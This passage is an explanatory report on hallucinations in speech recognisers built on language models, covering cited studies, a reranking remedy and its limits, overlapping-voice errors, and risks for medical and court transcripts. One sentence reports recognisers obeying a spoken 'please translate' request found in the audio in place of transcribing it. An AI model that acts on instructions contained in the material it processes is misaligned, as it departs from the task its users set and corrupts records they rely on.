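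Speech recognisers built on language models also fail in new ways. Kuang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) collected cases from four of them in *Likelihood-Constrained Acoustic Reranking for Training-Free Hallucination Mitigation in LLM-Based ASR*. Some recognisers translated mixed Chinese and English speech into a single language. Others followed the spoken request "please translate" instead of transcribing it. The team selected these cases, so the study does not show how common such failures are.

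Kuang and colleagues' remedy keeps only tokens at least 55% as probable as the most probable token, then picks whichever best matches the audio. It removed between 39% and 57% of the failures, depending on the model. However, only 29% of the 3,997 cases they audited became faithful transcripts, and 52% became ordinary recognition errors.

Overlapping voices also cause transcription errors. *Balancing ASR and diarization in end-to-end LLMs for multi-talker speech recognition* (2026) describes a model that repeated words like "yes" where voices overlapped. It kept doing this even after the developers removed those words from the training transcripts. They think the model could detect a second voice but not make out its words.

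### Medicine and courts

Koenecke and colleagues warn that a hallucination could add a drug to a patient's notes or put violent words in a defendant's mouth. Healthcare Brew (2024) raises a similar concern about the assessment records of patients with speech disorders. These are only possible harms, since Koenecke and colleagues tested research interviews, not transcripts used by clinics or courts. Atwany and colleagues tested material closer to those settings and found that Whisper large-v3 hallucinated in 4.5% of medical recordings and 15.4% of Supreme Court recordings, but these recordings also came from research collections.

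Software cannot yet detect invented text reliably. The best detector in the HALAS study, which uses the internal state of Whisper's decoder, caught 58.5% of the transcripts with hallucinations, and nearly half of its alarms were false. A clinic or court that deletes the recording therefore loses the only dependable way to check the transcript.
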